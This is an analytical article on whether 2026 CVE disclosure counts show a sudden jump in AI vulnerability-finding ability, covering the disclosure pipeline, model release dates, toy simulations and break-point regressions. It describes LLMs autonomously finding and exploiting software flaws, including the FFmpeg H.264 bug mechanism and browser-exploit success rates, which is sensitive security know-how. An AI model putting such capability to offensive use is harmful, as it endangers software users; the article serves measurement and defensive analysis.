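# Reading vulnerability disclosure records for signs of sudden jumps in AI capability

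## Vulnerability records and the question put to them

Vulnerability disclosure means telling a program's makers, and later the public, about a flaw that lets someone do what the program's security should prevent. Since 1999, the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list has given such flaws standard identifiers, which security staff use to make sure they are discussing the same flaw. Each published entry, or CVE record, covers one vulnerability. Academics have used the list to study how flaws are discovered and how long they last. In 2026, people also began to read it as evidence about progress in artificial intelligence, because large language models (LLMs), the technology behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT, had become good at finding vulnerabilities.

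Epoch AI, a research group that follows trends in AI, has a data set called *Cyber vulnerabilities* with 4,275 CVE records for January 2026 and 17,004 for October. Before this rise, the monthly count had taken about four years to double.

People disagree about what caused the rise, and in particular about whether AI made a capability jump, which is a much larger rise than the earlier trend predicts in what AI can find at fixed effort (the money, computing and human time that go into the search). When Anthropic announced its model Claude Mythos Preview in April, *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) called it a "substantial leap" and a "watershed moment for security". Two months later, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) described the same model as continuing "a long-term trend". In August, *How much has discovery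 accelerated?*, by the AI evaluation group METR, examined discovery rates across many fields. It found a sharp acceleration in vulnerabilities, but allowed that heavy spending on the search might be the only cause. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), which compares the capabilities of LLMs with a decade of public records, concludes that the share of the change due to AI "remains to be determined".

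A better model, a bigger budget and a looser rule about what gets a record would each increase the number of vulnerability records. To tell these causes apart, one has to know how records are created.

### From flaw to record

FFmpeg, a video-processing library that nearly every major video service relies on, had a vulnerability in its H.264 decoder for sixteen years. H.264 is a common video format that divides each frame into slices. The decoder keeps a table of which slice each block of the picture belongs to, and it first fills the table with the number 65,535 to mark every block as unassigned. Ordinary video has a handful of slices per frame, but if someone builds a frame with 65,536 slices, numbered from zero, the last slice is also number 65,535. The decoder then treats an unassigned block as part of that slice and writes to memory it should not touch. The underlying mistake was in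 the original code from 2003, and a rewrite in 2010 turned it into a vulnerability.

Fuzzing, the standard automated way to look for such flaws, had missed this one. A fuzzing tool feeds the program huge numbers of altered inputs and watches for crashes. FFmpeg has had a great deal of fuzzing, but an altered copy of a normal video will hardly ever contain 65,536 slices in one frame.

Mythos Preview found the flaw differently. Carlini and colleagues put the program and its source code in an isolated container, started the model there and asked it, in about a paragraph, to find a security vulnerability. In a typical run, the model reads the code, guesses where it might fail, runs the program to check, and writes a report with an input that triggers the flaw. Another copy of the model then filters out reports that are technically valid but trivial. Several hundred runs over FFmpeg cost roughly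 $10,000 and also found several other vulnerabilities.

After a flaw is discovered, people mostly determine the timing of what follows. Under coordinated disclosure, the finder reports the flaw privately to whoever maintains the code and keeps the details secret for a fixed period while the maintainer prepares a fix. The usual period is 90 days, and Anthropic allows up to 45 more. This practice relies on nobody else finding the same flaw in the meantime. Lbath and colleagues cite an older estimate that others rediscover only about 5.7% of privately held flaws each year, which would make that a safe assumption. It now looks less safe, because by October 2026 three parties had reported the same flaw in PHP, a programming language for websites, within six weeks of one another.

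Finders from outside a company often report through a bug bounty, a programme that pays for each valid report. The vendor usually credits them by name when it publishes the vulnerability. Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, counts about 7,200 outside people and teams credited with at least one vulnerability in 2024. A vendor's own engineers can skip the reporting stage and have no outsider's deadline to meet.

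The maintainer then has to work out whether the report is right. According to Lbath and colleagues, the confirmed share, meaning the fraction of reports found to be right, ranges from about 5% for curl, a data-transfer tool, in 2025 to 97% for the encryption library wolfSSL. So the number of reports a project receives is a poor guide to the number of vulnerabilities in it.

The next stage is fixing the vulnerability. The Zero Day Initiative, which coordinates disclosure between researchers and vendors, publishes the dates of each report and release. In a sample of its cases, the median time between the two was 96 to 119 days in every year from 2016 to 2026. A sudden rise in discoveries can leave more vulnerabilities waiting for a fix. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities the model had found.

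The flaw gets its identifier somewhere along this path. MITRE, an American non-profit, maintains the CVE list with sponsorship from the US Department of Homeland Security and its cybersecurity agency, CISA. Issuers, officially called CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs), do most of the work. They have authority to assign CVE identifiers and publish the records. According to the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2025), issuers include software vendors, open-source projects, independent researchers, national response teams and bug bounty companies. The issuer with the most appropriate scope, often the product's vendor, should have the first chance to assign an identifier. If the vendor is not an issuer and either will not ask for an identifier or does not answer, the finder can apply to MITRE as the issuer of last resort.

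The official definition of a vulnerability requires a weakness that someone can exploit to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability, and the rules advise against counting behaviour with no security impact. Issuers have a fair amount of discretion in applying these criteria to a particular bug. According to NIST's *CVEs and the NVD Process*, an issuer can also reserve an identifier while details are missing or reject a flaw that does not qualify, and a vendor can dispute an entry's validity even after publication.

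The finished record describes the flaw and the affected product, and often includes a severity score from 0 to 10 under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). Scores from 7.0 to 8.9 count as High, and scores of 9.0 or above count as Critical. Of the 2026 records, 43% name a finder. The record then passes, typically within an hour, to the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), which the standards agency NIST runs. NIST staff add a standard label for the type of weakness, a list of affected versions and, if the record lacks one, a severity score. They now aim to do this only for flaws that attackers are known to have used, flaws in software the federal government uses, and flaws in software that meets an official definition of "critical". For other flaws, researchers depend largely on what the issuer chose to write.

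The most important detail for graphing Epoch AI's monthly series is that its dates are publication dates. Each month's count therefore mixes flaws found recently with flaws that sat in a maintainer's queue for months. The publication delay, the time between discovery and publication, can also differ between projects.

### Why forecasters use the records anyway

Benchmarks test models more directly than vulnerability records, which depend on many human decisions between finding a flaw and recording it. A benchmark gives every model the same tasks, which lets researchers compare them at the same level of effort. But Carlini and colleagues write that Mythos Preview "mostly saturates" the benchmarks for finding flaws in source code that Anthropic had relied on, meaning it scores too near the top for them to measure further improvement. A model may also have seen the answers to tests built from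 known vulnerabilities in its training data. Anthropic has an internal test in which its models try to crash programs from about a thousand open-source repositories, but outsiders see only the results the company publishes.

Public tests that still separate the leading models may measure skills other than finding vulnerabilities. ExploitBench, which the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation uses, tests whether a model can build a working attack on a flaw, which is a different skill from noticing the flaw. Lbath and colleagues add that benchmarks rely on reproduced or deliberately injected vulnerabilities, so even a high score doesn't show whether a system has had the same success in real software, or how much human help it needed.

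CVE records have none of these defects, because they concern software that people actually run, and a model cannot have memorised a flaw that nobody had found. METR says it watches totals of this kind because they reflect how useful AI is in practice, whether it works alone or makes a human researcher faster. The collection that Lbath and colleagues analysed holds 304,028 records published since 2018, and the earliest LLM discoveries of unknown flaws in real software that they cite date from 2024. The records therefore also provide about six years of data for establishing a baseline without LLM discovery.

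CVE records contain no measure of effort, such as the hours or dollars spent finding a vulnerability, and few name the tool used. Mosk points out that a disclosure count reflects discovery, validation and the decision to publish combined. A capability jump is, by definition, a sudden increase in what AI finds at fixed effort, so the records can provide only indirect evidence of one.

Heavily audited projects, such as the browser Firefox, curl and the encryption library OpenSSL, attract interest mainly because a sudden rise in their CVE records is harder to attribute to past neglect. If a neglected program suddenly acquires fifty CVE records, a remarkable new model may have examined it, or somebody may have looked at it properly for the first time, and an older tool would have done nearly as well. The second explanation is weaker for Firefox, because capable people with good tools have searched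 it for years. Carlini and colleagues argue for testing on such code for the same reason. They say that the trivial bugs have mostly gone and that what remains is "almost by definition" hard to find. Their best-known example is a 27-year-old flaw that Mythos Preview found in OpenBSD, an operating system known above all for its security. The flaw lets an attacker crash a machine over the network.

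The argument holds only if earlier searches used up the easy flaws, and the evidence on that is mixed. Lbath and colleagues cite one study that found no clear depletion in mature software and another that found a decline in OpenBSD after years of audits. If many moderately easy flaws remain even in well-searched code, a big enough budget could raise the count there too, without any jump in ability. Audited projects therefore weaken the spending explanation but do not rule it out.

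### AI releases and access programmes in 2026

Linking a change in the records to AI requires dates that distinguish when a model existed from when people could use it. These are the main events of 2026.

- 5 February: Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.6. According to Axios' *Anthropic's new model is a pro at finding security flaws* (2026), its testers had already used the model to find more than 500 previously unknown vulnerabilities in open-source code. OpenAI also dates to February its first model that it treats as "High" in cybersecurity capability.
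- March: The first partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme of early access for defensive work, are already using Mythos Preview, by Mosk's account.
- 7 April: Anthropic announces Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing together. There are twelve launch partners, among them Apple, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic itself, and more than 40 other organisations also get access. Anthropic commits up to $100 million in usage credits. IBM announces on 19 May that it has joined.
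- 14 April: SiliconANGLE (2026) reports on OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme, which relies on automated verification of users, and on free security scanning that has reached more than 1,000 open-source projects.
- 23 April: OpenAI releases its model GPT-5.5, and developers can build on it from the next day, as OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) records. A specialised version, GPT-5.5-Cyber, and a programme for trusted partners follow on 7 May.
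- 2 June: Anthropic extends Glasswing to about 150 new organisations in more than 15 countries. Its partners have by then found over 10,000 flaws that they rate high or critical.
- 9 June: Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 for general use and Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, for a small group of Glasswing partners. Three days later US export controls lead it to suspend both for everyone. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) dates the US government's approval for some American organisations to use Mythos 5 again to 26 June, and the return of Fable 5 to 1 July.
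- August: GLM 5.3 appears as an open-weight model, one that anybody can download and run. In a comparison by Anthropic that Lbath and colleagues cite, it built complete browser exploits in 12% of attempts, against 14% for Mythos Preview.
- 21 August: Anthropic adds Mythos 5 to Claude Security, its product for scanning code, and starts a $35 million fund for open-source security, both in Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026).
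- 3 September: OpenAI releases GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes as its first model at the "Critical" level of cyber capability. Selected organisations get it first and paying users some days later, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).
- 9 November: Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 follow, again one model in two versions. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) opens Mythos to organisations that apply through its verification programmes.

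None of these dates translates directly into a date in the CVE list. If Anthropic reported a flaw to an outside maintainer on 7 April, the details could stay secret until 6 July under a 90-day deadline, or until 20 August with the extra 45 days. A vendor that found a similar flaw in its own product could publish as soon as the fix was ready. Epoch AI also notes that work with Mythos Preview before its announcement may have raised the previous month's count. METR doesn't choose a model and instead uses January 2026 as its candidate breakpoint, a month before the first release on the list.

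## What a count depends on and what a jump in capability would do to it

Several quantities connect the ability of AI models to the monthly number of CVE records, and each can change without the others. The number of records that come out of a month's searching is a product:

records = findable flaws × chance of finding each × share reported × share confirmed × records per flaw

The publication delay then spreads these records over the following months. Because the factors multiply, the total can more than double without a jump in any single factor. If three factors each rise by 30%, the count grows 2.2-fold, close to the 2.3-fold increase that Lbath and colleagues measured between 2025 and 2026.

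### The factors one by one

Findable flaws are those that current tools could find with enough searching. Their number depends on the tools as well as the code. Fuzzing can find a flaw that crashes a program, but not a website's failure to check whether a user may open a file. Mosk classes missing permission checks, broken logins and weak cryptography as flaws that no automatic test can confirm, since recognising them requires understanding how the software is meant to behave. The number also changes when the tools don't, because developers add flaws with new code and remove them with fixes.

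The chance of finding a given flaw depends on the tool and on effort. While that chance is small, doubling the effort roughly doubles it. Yield, the number of real vulnerabilities found per unit of effort, equals the stock of findable flaws times the chance that one unit of effort finds a given flaw. Yield therefore falls as the stock shrinks, even if the tool is unchanged.

Researchers also shift their effort between projects. Mosk estimates that outside researchers who had worked only on the code of Glasswing firms reported 57% fewer vulnerabilities there after the launch, and about two and a half times as many in the code of other non-Chinese vendors. Some of the rise at vendors without Mythos Preview may therefore have come from researchers who moved from vendors that had it.

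The share of found flaws that get reported is below one because some finders choose not to disclose them. An attacker has no reason to report a flaw, and a company can fix its own product without telling anyone. A company that decides to disclose more raises its count without finding more flaws.

The share confirmed would be close to one if maintainers had time to check everything, since it concerns real flaws only. False reports lower it by using up that time. With a confirmed share of 5%, as at curl in 2025, a maintainer reads twenty reports for every real vulnerability and may not get to all of them. (The confirmed share that a project publishes isn't quite the factor in the formula, because it also counts the false reports.)

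The number of CVE records per flaw depends largely on rules and habit. A project may put several security fixes into one CVE record and publish others without any. If the organization that issues its records starts including minor bugs it used to leave out, the count can rise suddenly.

Shortening the publication delay can produce a burst of records even if the rate of discovery stays the same. Suppose a project finds 20 flaws a month and publishes them after three months, then cuts the delay to one month. The 40 flaws from two months of waiting are now published in addition to the usual 20 a month. Mosk checked whether a shorter delay explains the rise at the Glasswing firms, using the gap between the day an issuer reserves an identifier and the day it publishes the record. The median gap fell from 75 days to 22. Relative to Chinese firms, however, the extra records had waited less than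 three months, and the number that had waited longer did not change. This is evidence against the release of an old backlog. Mosk adds that it doesn't prove quick publication after discovery, because a vendor's own team can repair a flaw before reserving an identifier.

Delays also differ widely between finders. By November 2026, maintainers had fixed 165 of the 3,216 reports that Anthropic had sent them directly, or 5%, according to Lbath and colleagues. Google's AI agent Big Sleep had sent far fewer reports, and maintainers had fixed 82 of 87. The programmes differ in their targets and in the quality and severity of their reports, so the way they report may not explain the gap. Whatever the reason, most of the vulnerabilities Anthropic found in this period could reach the CVE list months later or not at all.

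Some vendors also publish on a fixed calendar. METR notes that Microsoft releases its records in monthly batches and gives each one the date of its fix. Oracle publishes quarterly, so even a steady rate of discovery produces a spike every three months.

### A permanent gain that leaves a temporary burst

In an invented example, a project has 1,000 findable flaws. Each month searchers find 2% of them, or 20, and every flaw they find gets a fix and one record. New code adds 20 flaws a month, so the total stays at 1,000. Then a model becomes available that finds 10% of the existing flaws each month for the same effort.

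In the first month, searchers find 100 flaws. Taking away 100 and adding 20 leaves 920, so they find 92 the next month, then 85, then 78. After *n* months, the monthly count is 20 + 80 × 0.9^*n*. The excess over 20 halves every six to seven months, and a year after the burst began, the count is down to 43. The stock eventually settles at 200, and searchers finding 10% of it each month again find 20.

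A permanent fivefold gain in ability thus produces a temporary burst of 800 extra finds. In the long run, searchers can't find flaws faster than developers add them, so the count eventually depends on how quickly new flaws appear, not on searchers' skill. The stock of flaws in real projects may shrink more slowly than in this example, or hardly at all, since the evidence on depletion is mixed.

Publication delay blurs the start of the burst. If each month's finds are published in equal parts over that month and the next two, the monthly published count goes from 20 to 47, 71, 92 and then 85. The sudden rise in finds becomes a three-month climb in the records, so somebody who had only the records would probably describe the change as gradual and date it too late.

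Now suppose searchers keep the old model but put in five times as much effort. Each unit of effort still finds 2% of the stock, so five units find 10%, and the monthly counts are identical to those from the better model. (Five independent searches would find 9.6%, because they would sometimes hit the same flaw.) No statistical test on the counts could distinguish the better model from the extra effort.

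The two cases do differ in yield. If the original effort is one unit, the better model yields 100 flaws per unit in its first month and the bigger budget yields 20. A year later the figures are 43 and 9. But the better model's yield eventually falls to 20 per unit, where the old model began, because the new model is five times as good but only a fifth of the flaws remain. Comparing yields several years apart could therefore miss the gain entirely. Running both models on the same version of the code would be safer. With 200 flaws left, one unit of effort would find 4 with the old model and 20 with the new one.

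### Flaws that older tools could not find

A new model might also find flaws that older tools would have missed no matter how much effort people put in. Suppose the project contains 2,000 of these, which have built up at ten a month over nearly seventeen years. The new model finds 10% of them each month, as it does with the original 1,000, so it finds 300 flaws in its first month.

A large enough budget can still match that month. With fifteen times the effort, the old model finds 30% of its 1,000 flaws, also 300. It then runs through its smaller stock much faster:

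| Change | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 | Month 4 | Month 13 | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better model, same effort | 100 | 92 | 85 | 78 | 43 | 20 |
| Old model, 5 times the effort | 100 | 92 | 85 | 78 | 43 | 20 |
| Better model that reaches 2,000 more flaws, same effort | 300 | 273 | 249 | 227 | 106 | 30 |
| Old model, 15 times the effort | 300 | 216 | 157 | 116 | 24 | 20 |

The new model's count stays higher for years and settles at 30, because it also catches the ten hard flaws that developers add each month. In a real project nobody knows the size of the stock, so a slow decline is only weak evidence that a model has reached new kinds of flaws. The evidence is stronger if an older model, given the same code and a generous budget, fails to find what the new one found.

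In practice, "at any effort" means at any feasible level of effort. Fuzzing could in principle have found the FFmpeg flaw, but it would have taken longer than anyone could wait.

Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, separate reach from speed in a similar way. Their subject is AI agents that improve algorithms, and they compare the possible improvements to apples on a tree. A person can reach every apple. A robot picks faster, but only up to a certain height, below which a fraction λ of the apples hang. If *r* is the rate at which each finds apples and *x* is the spending on each, with H for the human and A for the agent, then

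share of apples left = λ × e^(−*r*_H *x*_H − *r*_A *x*_A) + (1 − λ) × e^(−*r*_H *x*_H)

The first term covers the low apples, which both can pick, and the second covers the high ones, which only the human can pick. The agent's rate and spending appear only as the product *r*_A *x*_A, so within a given reach, a model five times as good leaves the tree in the same state as a budget five times as large. Spending more on the agent does not change λ. In the invented project, the old model's λ is one third.

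The model implies that each new generation of agents brings a burst of progress and then diminishing returns, and that running the same agent twice doesn't give twice the benefit. An agent also gains little where another agent has already been. Software differs from the apple tree in that developers keep adding flaws. Cunningham and Shetty also assume that finding one apple doesn't help locate the next, whereas a person who finds a flaw often looks for similar mistakes nearby.

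They expect total progress to look smooth in practice, partly because labs release models in quick succession and keep improving the software around them. A series of small jumps, each with its own publication delay, could therefore look like steady growth in the disclosure records.

### Measuring a jump in months

Saying that a capability jump is "much larger" than the earlier trend predicts requires a unit. AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI may develop, measures jumps in the history of technology by how many years of progress at the earlier rate arrived at once. Its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* gives the example of a measure that stood at 600 five years ago, had been rising by 2 a year, and now reaches 800. It has gained 100 years of progress in five years, so the discontinuity is 95 years. Because the method subtracts the elapsed time, it counts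 no jump when a technology stands still for a century and then catches up with its old trend.

Months are a better unit than years for measuring jumps in AI capability. Suppose the number of flaws that the best model finds in the same code on the same budget had been doubling every six months. A fivefold gain is 2.3 doublings, or 14 months of progress. If it comes one month after the previous best model, the jump is 13 months, because one month of progress was expected. If the number had been doubling every two months, the same gain would be a jump of less than four months.

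The result thus depends heavily on the earlier trend, which people can disagree about. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, a newsletter article, applies this reasoning to general ability, using Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks. The scores, read off a graph, are about 153 for Claude Opus 4.6 and about 161 for Mythos Preview, two months later. At the earlier pace of 15.7 points a year, eight points are six months of progress. But Anthropic's estimate that growth became 4.28 times as fast after Opus 4.6 implies 8.6 months. If the break in the trend is placed one model earlier, at Opus 4.5, Anthropic's estimate of the speed-up falls to 1.86 times. AI Impacts would also subtract the two months that passed from the six- and 8.6-month figures, leaving a jump of roughly four to seven months. Epoch AI separately puts Mythos Preview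 about seven months ahead of trend on cyber benchmarks, most of which test the writing of exploits. Neither figure measures how many flaws the model finds.

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last updated in 2020) covers 38 trends, chosen because they seemed likely to contain jumps. It calls a discontinuity robust only if a researcher judges that the earlier trend was clear enough for the new point to be a real departure from it. It found 88 discontinuities of at least ten years, and only 20 were robust. AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition system often described as a breakthrough in AI, was not a discontinuity of at least ten years on any of the three error measures tried, though the earlier trend came from just two years of competition results.

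The method gives a misleading answer when applied directly to the total number of CVE records. The monthly count used to double about every four years, but it nearly quadrupled between January and October 2026. That is almost eight years of growth in nine months, or a "jump" of about seven years. This figure includes changes in every factor in the product, including effort, which the definition of a capability jump holds fixed.

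### Slope changes and thresholds

In a slope change, growth becomes permanently faster but the level doesn't jump. Land speed records come close to a pure case. According to AI Impacts, their rate of improvement rose from 1.8 to 164 miles per hour per year shortly after the first jet-propelled vehicle, yet no record was more than ten years ahead of the linear trend across all records. A jump and a slope change can also happen together. In 1956 the Fairey Delta 2, a British jet aircraft, set an airspeed record 19 years ahead of trend, and average growth then rose from 16 to 129 miles per hour per year.

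One high point can't show whether the trend has become faster. AI Impacts therefore doesn't assume a faster trend after one discontinuity, but does after two in a row. Claude Opus 4.7, released nine days after Mythos Preview was announced, was back on the earlier trend line of the index that Anthropic used. The newsletter article explains that Mythos Preview probably arrived too late to help much with Opus 4.7. It says the jump is probably an outlier, but neither its author nor Anthropic claims to know whether the faster pace will continue.

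METR looks only for slope changes in its discovery data. This is sensible for vulnerability records because publication delay can make a sudden jump look like a gradual rise. For the same reason, a slope change in the records may come from a jump in ability.

Waiting for more data is of limited help. In the invented project, suppose the share of flaws found each month starts at 2% and grows by a fifth every month, with no jump. Monthly finds would climb for thirteen months, peak at 107 and then fall, even though the tools were still improving as fast as before, so a falling count would not show that progress in AI had stopped.

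Smooth progress can also cause a sudden rise in records when it makes searching profitable. If a find in some project is worth $5,000 to the finder but costs $20,000 in computing and labour, hardly anyone will search for one. Lbath and colleagues project that the cost of a validated finding will soon be falling by a factor of 4.7 a year. At that rate, it would drop below $5,000 after about eleven months. Searching would then be profitable, and effort could go from almost nothing to as much as people can afford. The records would jump without any sudden change in the models, while the number of finds at fixed effort would keep rising along the same smooth curve.

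Maintainers can have a threshold too. If checking a report takes an hour, a maintainer spends 20 hours to find each real vulnerability when 5% of reports are confirmed, and two hours when 50% are. Somewhere between those percentages, a maintainer who had been ignoring AI reports may decide to read them.

Another threshold comes when a system no longer needs a person to guide each search, so that computing power limits the effort rather than the number of skilled people. Lbath and colleagues describe the autonomy of AI systems as rising steadily since 2024, one level at a time. In their account, a system first found flaws unattended and with expert precision in August 2025, five months before METR's candidate breakpoint. This fits a threshold effect fairly well. However, they say it took until May 2026, with Mythos Preview, for a system to reach the same precision in code that experts and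 fuzzing tools had searched for years, so a jump confined to the hardest code is also possible.

### What each cause predicts

A better model, more spending, a changed counting rule and the spread of an existing tool to new users can all raise a project's vulnerability count. A threshold effect would appear as more spending, wider use, or both. Readers need evidence beyond the count to tell these causes apart, and the invented project gives some idea of what to expect.

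Timing can help identify the cause of a rise in disclosures if some projects get a model before others. Mosk compares the Glasswing firms with Chinese firms, which Anthropic does not serve, and finds that the Glasswing firms' disclosures more than doubled relative to those of the Chinese firms. But Anthropic provided usage credits along with the model, so a bigger budget could also explain the timing.

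The share of reports confirmed as real is more useful. Suppose each unit of effort in the invented project also produces 20 false reports a month, whichever model is used. At the start, half of all reports are real. If spending rises fivefold, the share stays at 50% in the first month but falls to 30% a year later because fewer flaws are left to find. With the better model, the share is 83% in the first month and 68% a year later.

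The age of the flaws found is weaker evidence of a jump than one might expect. If each flaw in the invented project has a 2% chance of being found each month, it survives for 50 months on average. When the rate rises to 10%, searchers find five times as many flaws, both old and young, so the average age of the first month's finds is still 50 months. The average rises, to 83 months, only when the new model reaches the hard flaws, which have been piling up for nearly seventeen years. The number of old flaws found is therefore weak evidence. Their share of all finds is better evidence, but it can also mislead if somebody pays for a search of old code.

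Cost per find is close to a direct measurement of yield. If a unit of effort costs $20,000, a find costs $1,000 at the start. The better model cuts this to $200, which rises to about $470 after a year. With five times the spending on the old model, a find still costs $1,000 at first and about $2,350 after a year. Cheaper computing complicates the comparison because it lowers the cost per find even when the model hasn't changed.

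Duplicate reports provide a check that hardly depends on counting rules. If a finder keeps a flaw secret and others find 2% of the flaws each month, there is a 22% chance that somebody else will find it within a year. At 10% a month, the chance is 72%. The older estimate that Lbath and colleagues cite, 5.7% a year, is only about 0.5% a month. A rise in this rate would show that people are searching for flaws more thoroughly, but not whether better models or more money made that possible. People who run the same model also tend to find the same flaws, so duplicates can make a search look more thorough than it was.

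| Evidence | Better model | More spending | Changed counting rule | Spread of an existing tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timing across projects | Follows each project's date of access, plus its publication delay | Follows the money, with or without a new model | Same date for all projects under one issuer | Staggered over months, long after the tool's release |
| Confirmed share | Rises | Steady at first, then falls as flaws run out | Rises under a looser rule, even for the same reports | Often falls, as new users send unchecked reports |
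| Age of flaws | Rises if the model reaches flaws that older tools could not; otherwise steady, then falls | Steady, then falls, unless the money goes to old code | Steady, unless old fixes get records afterwards | Rises in code that nobody had searched properly; otherwise steady |
| Finds in code already searched by older models | Many, on the same budget | Some, at a rising cost | No new finds, only more records | Few |
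| Cost per find | Drops at the release, then creeps up | Steady, then rises | Unchanged per flaw, lower per record | About what the first users paid |
| Duplicate reports | Few while one team has the model, many once it is common | More, if separate teams spend the money | No change | Many |

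## Total CVE counts and the tests for a break in them

People most often cite the total number of CVE records per month as evidence of a jump. The figures below are Epoch AI's as of 5 December 2026 and come from the CVE Program's public repository.

| Month | 2025 | 2026 | Change from previous month, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 4,249 | 4,275 | −21% |
| February | 3,671 | 4,417 | +3% |
| March | 3,993 | 5,923 | +34% |
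| April | 4,028 | 5,649 | −5% |
| May | 3,977 | 6,824 | +21% |
| June | 3,672 | 7,815 | +15% |
| July | 3,725 | 9,756 | +25% |
| August | 3,498 | 12,252 | +26% |
| September | 4,312 | 14,922 | +22% |
| October | 4,235 | 17,001 | +14% |
| November | 3,009 | 17,223 | +1% |
| December | 5,432 | 3,291 (first days only) | |

April, the month in which Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, had fewer records than March. The count then grew by 14 to 26% a month until October and almost stopped growing in November. (November is a day shorter, so the number of records per day still rose by about 5%.)

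Other counts differ somewhat. Cornelißen (2026), in *100.000 CVEs*, reports that the security company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 records for 2026 by 13 November, while the website CVE.ICU had 97,664 the next morning. That difference hardly matters, but a count by Google's threat researchers rose more slowly than Epoch AI's. According to Greig (2026), in *Google*, it went from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August, a 2.1-fold rise, while Epoch AI's rose 2.9-fold. Google's count was already above 10,000 in July, so it grew by at most 7% in August, when Epoch AI's grew by 26%.

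Lbath and colleagues' figure is within about 1% of Epoch AI's. They used a copy of the CVE list taken on 31 October to compare the first ten months of 2026 with the same months of 2025, which removes seasonal effects. The total rose from 39,638 to 89,749. In the first half of the study, AI agents searched more than 50,000 sources for evidence of what LLM systems could do and when, and two of the authors reviewed each of the 128 resulting dated steps. In the second half, the team collected 503 statements by labs, maintainers, agencies and researchers about the expected consequences, reduced them to seven questions (such as whether there is a surge, whether it will pass and whether the new finds are more severe), and looked for answers in the records. Taking the questions from these statements makes it harder to build a case from whichever feature of the data looks most striking. Comparing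 the two totals gives the size of the rise, but finding out when it began and whether it was sudden requires the monthly series.

### A step or a slope change

If the arrival of one model had raised the count to a new level, the series would show a step, which publication delay would stretch into a climb. That climb took three months in the invented project. The real one took at least six, and the monthly additions grew for most of that time, from 1,175 extra records in May to 2,670 in September. The longest of Anthropic's deadlines for flaws reported at the launch ran out on 20 August, so growth in September and October probably came from flaws found later, or from reports that maintainers had left past the deadline.

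A simple test is to fit a step and a change in slope to the logarithms of the 23 monthly counts from January 2025 to November 2026. Both models start with a level count, which in some month either moves to a higher level and stays there (the step) or starts growing by a fixed percentage each month (the slope change). Each has three parameters: the starting level, the size of the change and its date. The best-fitting step is in June 2026, and its squared error is more than four times that of the best-fitting slope change.

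The best-fitting slope change starts from January 2026, with the count growing by 17% a month. A start from December or February fits nearly as well. A start from March, which makes April the first month of growth, has a squared error 59% larger than the best. The climb therefore seems to have begun before the launch of Mythos Preview, at about the date METR uses as its candidate breakpoint. But this result depends a good deal on the unusually high count in March. Without that month, a start just before the launch is only 20% worse than the best alternative, and 22 noisy points are too few to reliably establish a difference of that size.

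We also can't tell from the fit whether the growth ended in November, because letting it stop after October reduces the squared error by less than 2%.

### Segmented Poisson regression

In mid-2026, Empirical Security's *Looking for the AI vulnerability flood* used a more formal method, a segmented Poisson regression of the monthly CVE total since 2017. This is a standard way to look for a change in the growth of a count.

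A Poisson distribution describes how many events occur in a period if they occur independently of one another at some average rate. The regression lets the average change over time:

log μ_t = *a* + *b* × *t* + *c* × max(0, *t* − τ)

Here μ_t is the expected count in month *t*, and τ is the month of the break. The logarithm of the expected count grows by *b* a month before the break and by *b* + *c* a month afterwards. For each possible τ, the analyst finds the values of *a*, *b* and *c* that make the observed counts most probable, and then chooses the τ for which that probability is highest.

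A model with more breaks always fits at least as well, so the analyst also needs a rule for when to stop adding them. Empirical Security used the Bayesian Information Criterion:

BIC = *p* × ln *n* − 2 × ln *L*

*L* is the probability of the data under the fitted model, *p* is the number of parameters and *n* is the number of months. The model with the lowest BIC wins. From January 2017 to May 2026 there are 113 months, so each extra parameter costs 4.7 points. A new break adds two parameters, its date and the change in slope, and has to improve the fit by 9.5 points to be worth including. (With normally distributed errors, the slope change fitted above beats the single step by 33 points.)

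Empirical Security found that growth in CVE counts sped up in October 2022, which it describes as "certainly before the AI era". It then examined each of the 100 issuers with the most records. Only 24 had accelerated measurably in the previous 18 months, and the others had held steady or declined. It also set apart issuers that had been accelerating ever since they began publishing, because AI reports could hardly explain their acceleration.

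The October 2022 date for the break isn't very secure, because sources differ on how the CVE total changed that year. In *What do 2025 CVE numbers mean*, the security blogger Jericho (2026) reports that the annual total fell by 591 from 2021 to 2022, after rising by more than 6,000 the year before. Epoch AI's monthly figures add up to a rise of 4,785 between the same two years. If the total was roughly flat in 2022, as in Jericho's count, faster growth from October could simply be the end of a lull.

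The finding about issuers was reasonable for its date, but the later months have made it outdated. The October total was 2.5 times the May total, and a few high months at the end of a nine-year series have little influence on a fitted slope. By the end of October, Lbath and colleagues found increases at about two thirds of the largest issuers, though six of them supplied two thirds of the extra records. The two results aren't directly comparable, because an issuer that keeps growing at its old rate has an increase but no acceleration. Still, the newer data make it hard to argue that most large issuers were continuing as before.

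Empirical Security also lists weaknesses in its own method. Some issuers publish quarterly or irregularly, which a monthly model handles badly. The logarithm in the formula implies exponential growth within each segment, which cannot continue for long, so the model forecasts poorly. A more serious problem is the assumption that each record appears independently of the others.

### What the 2025 data do to a Poisson model

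In a Poisson distribution, the variance equals the mean. The 2025 counts in Epoch AI's series average 3,983 a month. If they followed a Poisson distribution, their standard deviation, the typical distance from the average, would be about 63, the square root of 3,983. The actual standard deviation is 587, which makes the variance about 86 times the mean.

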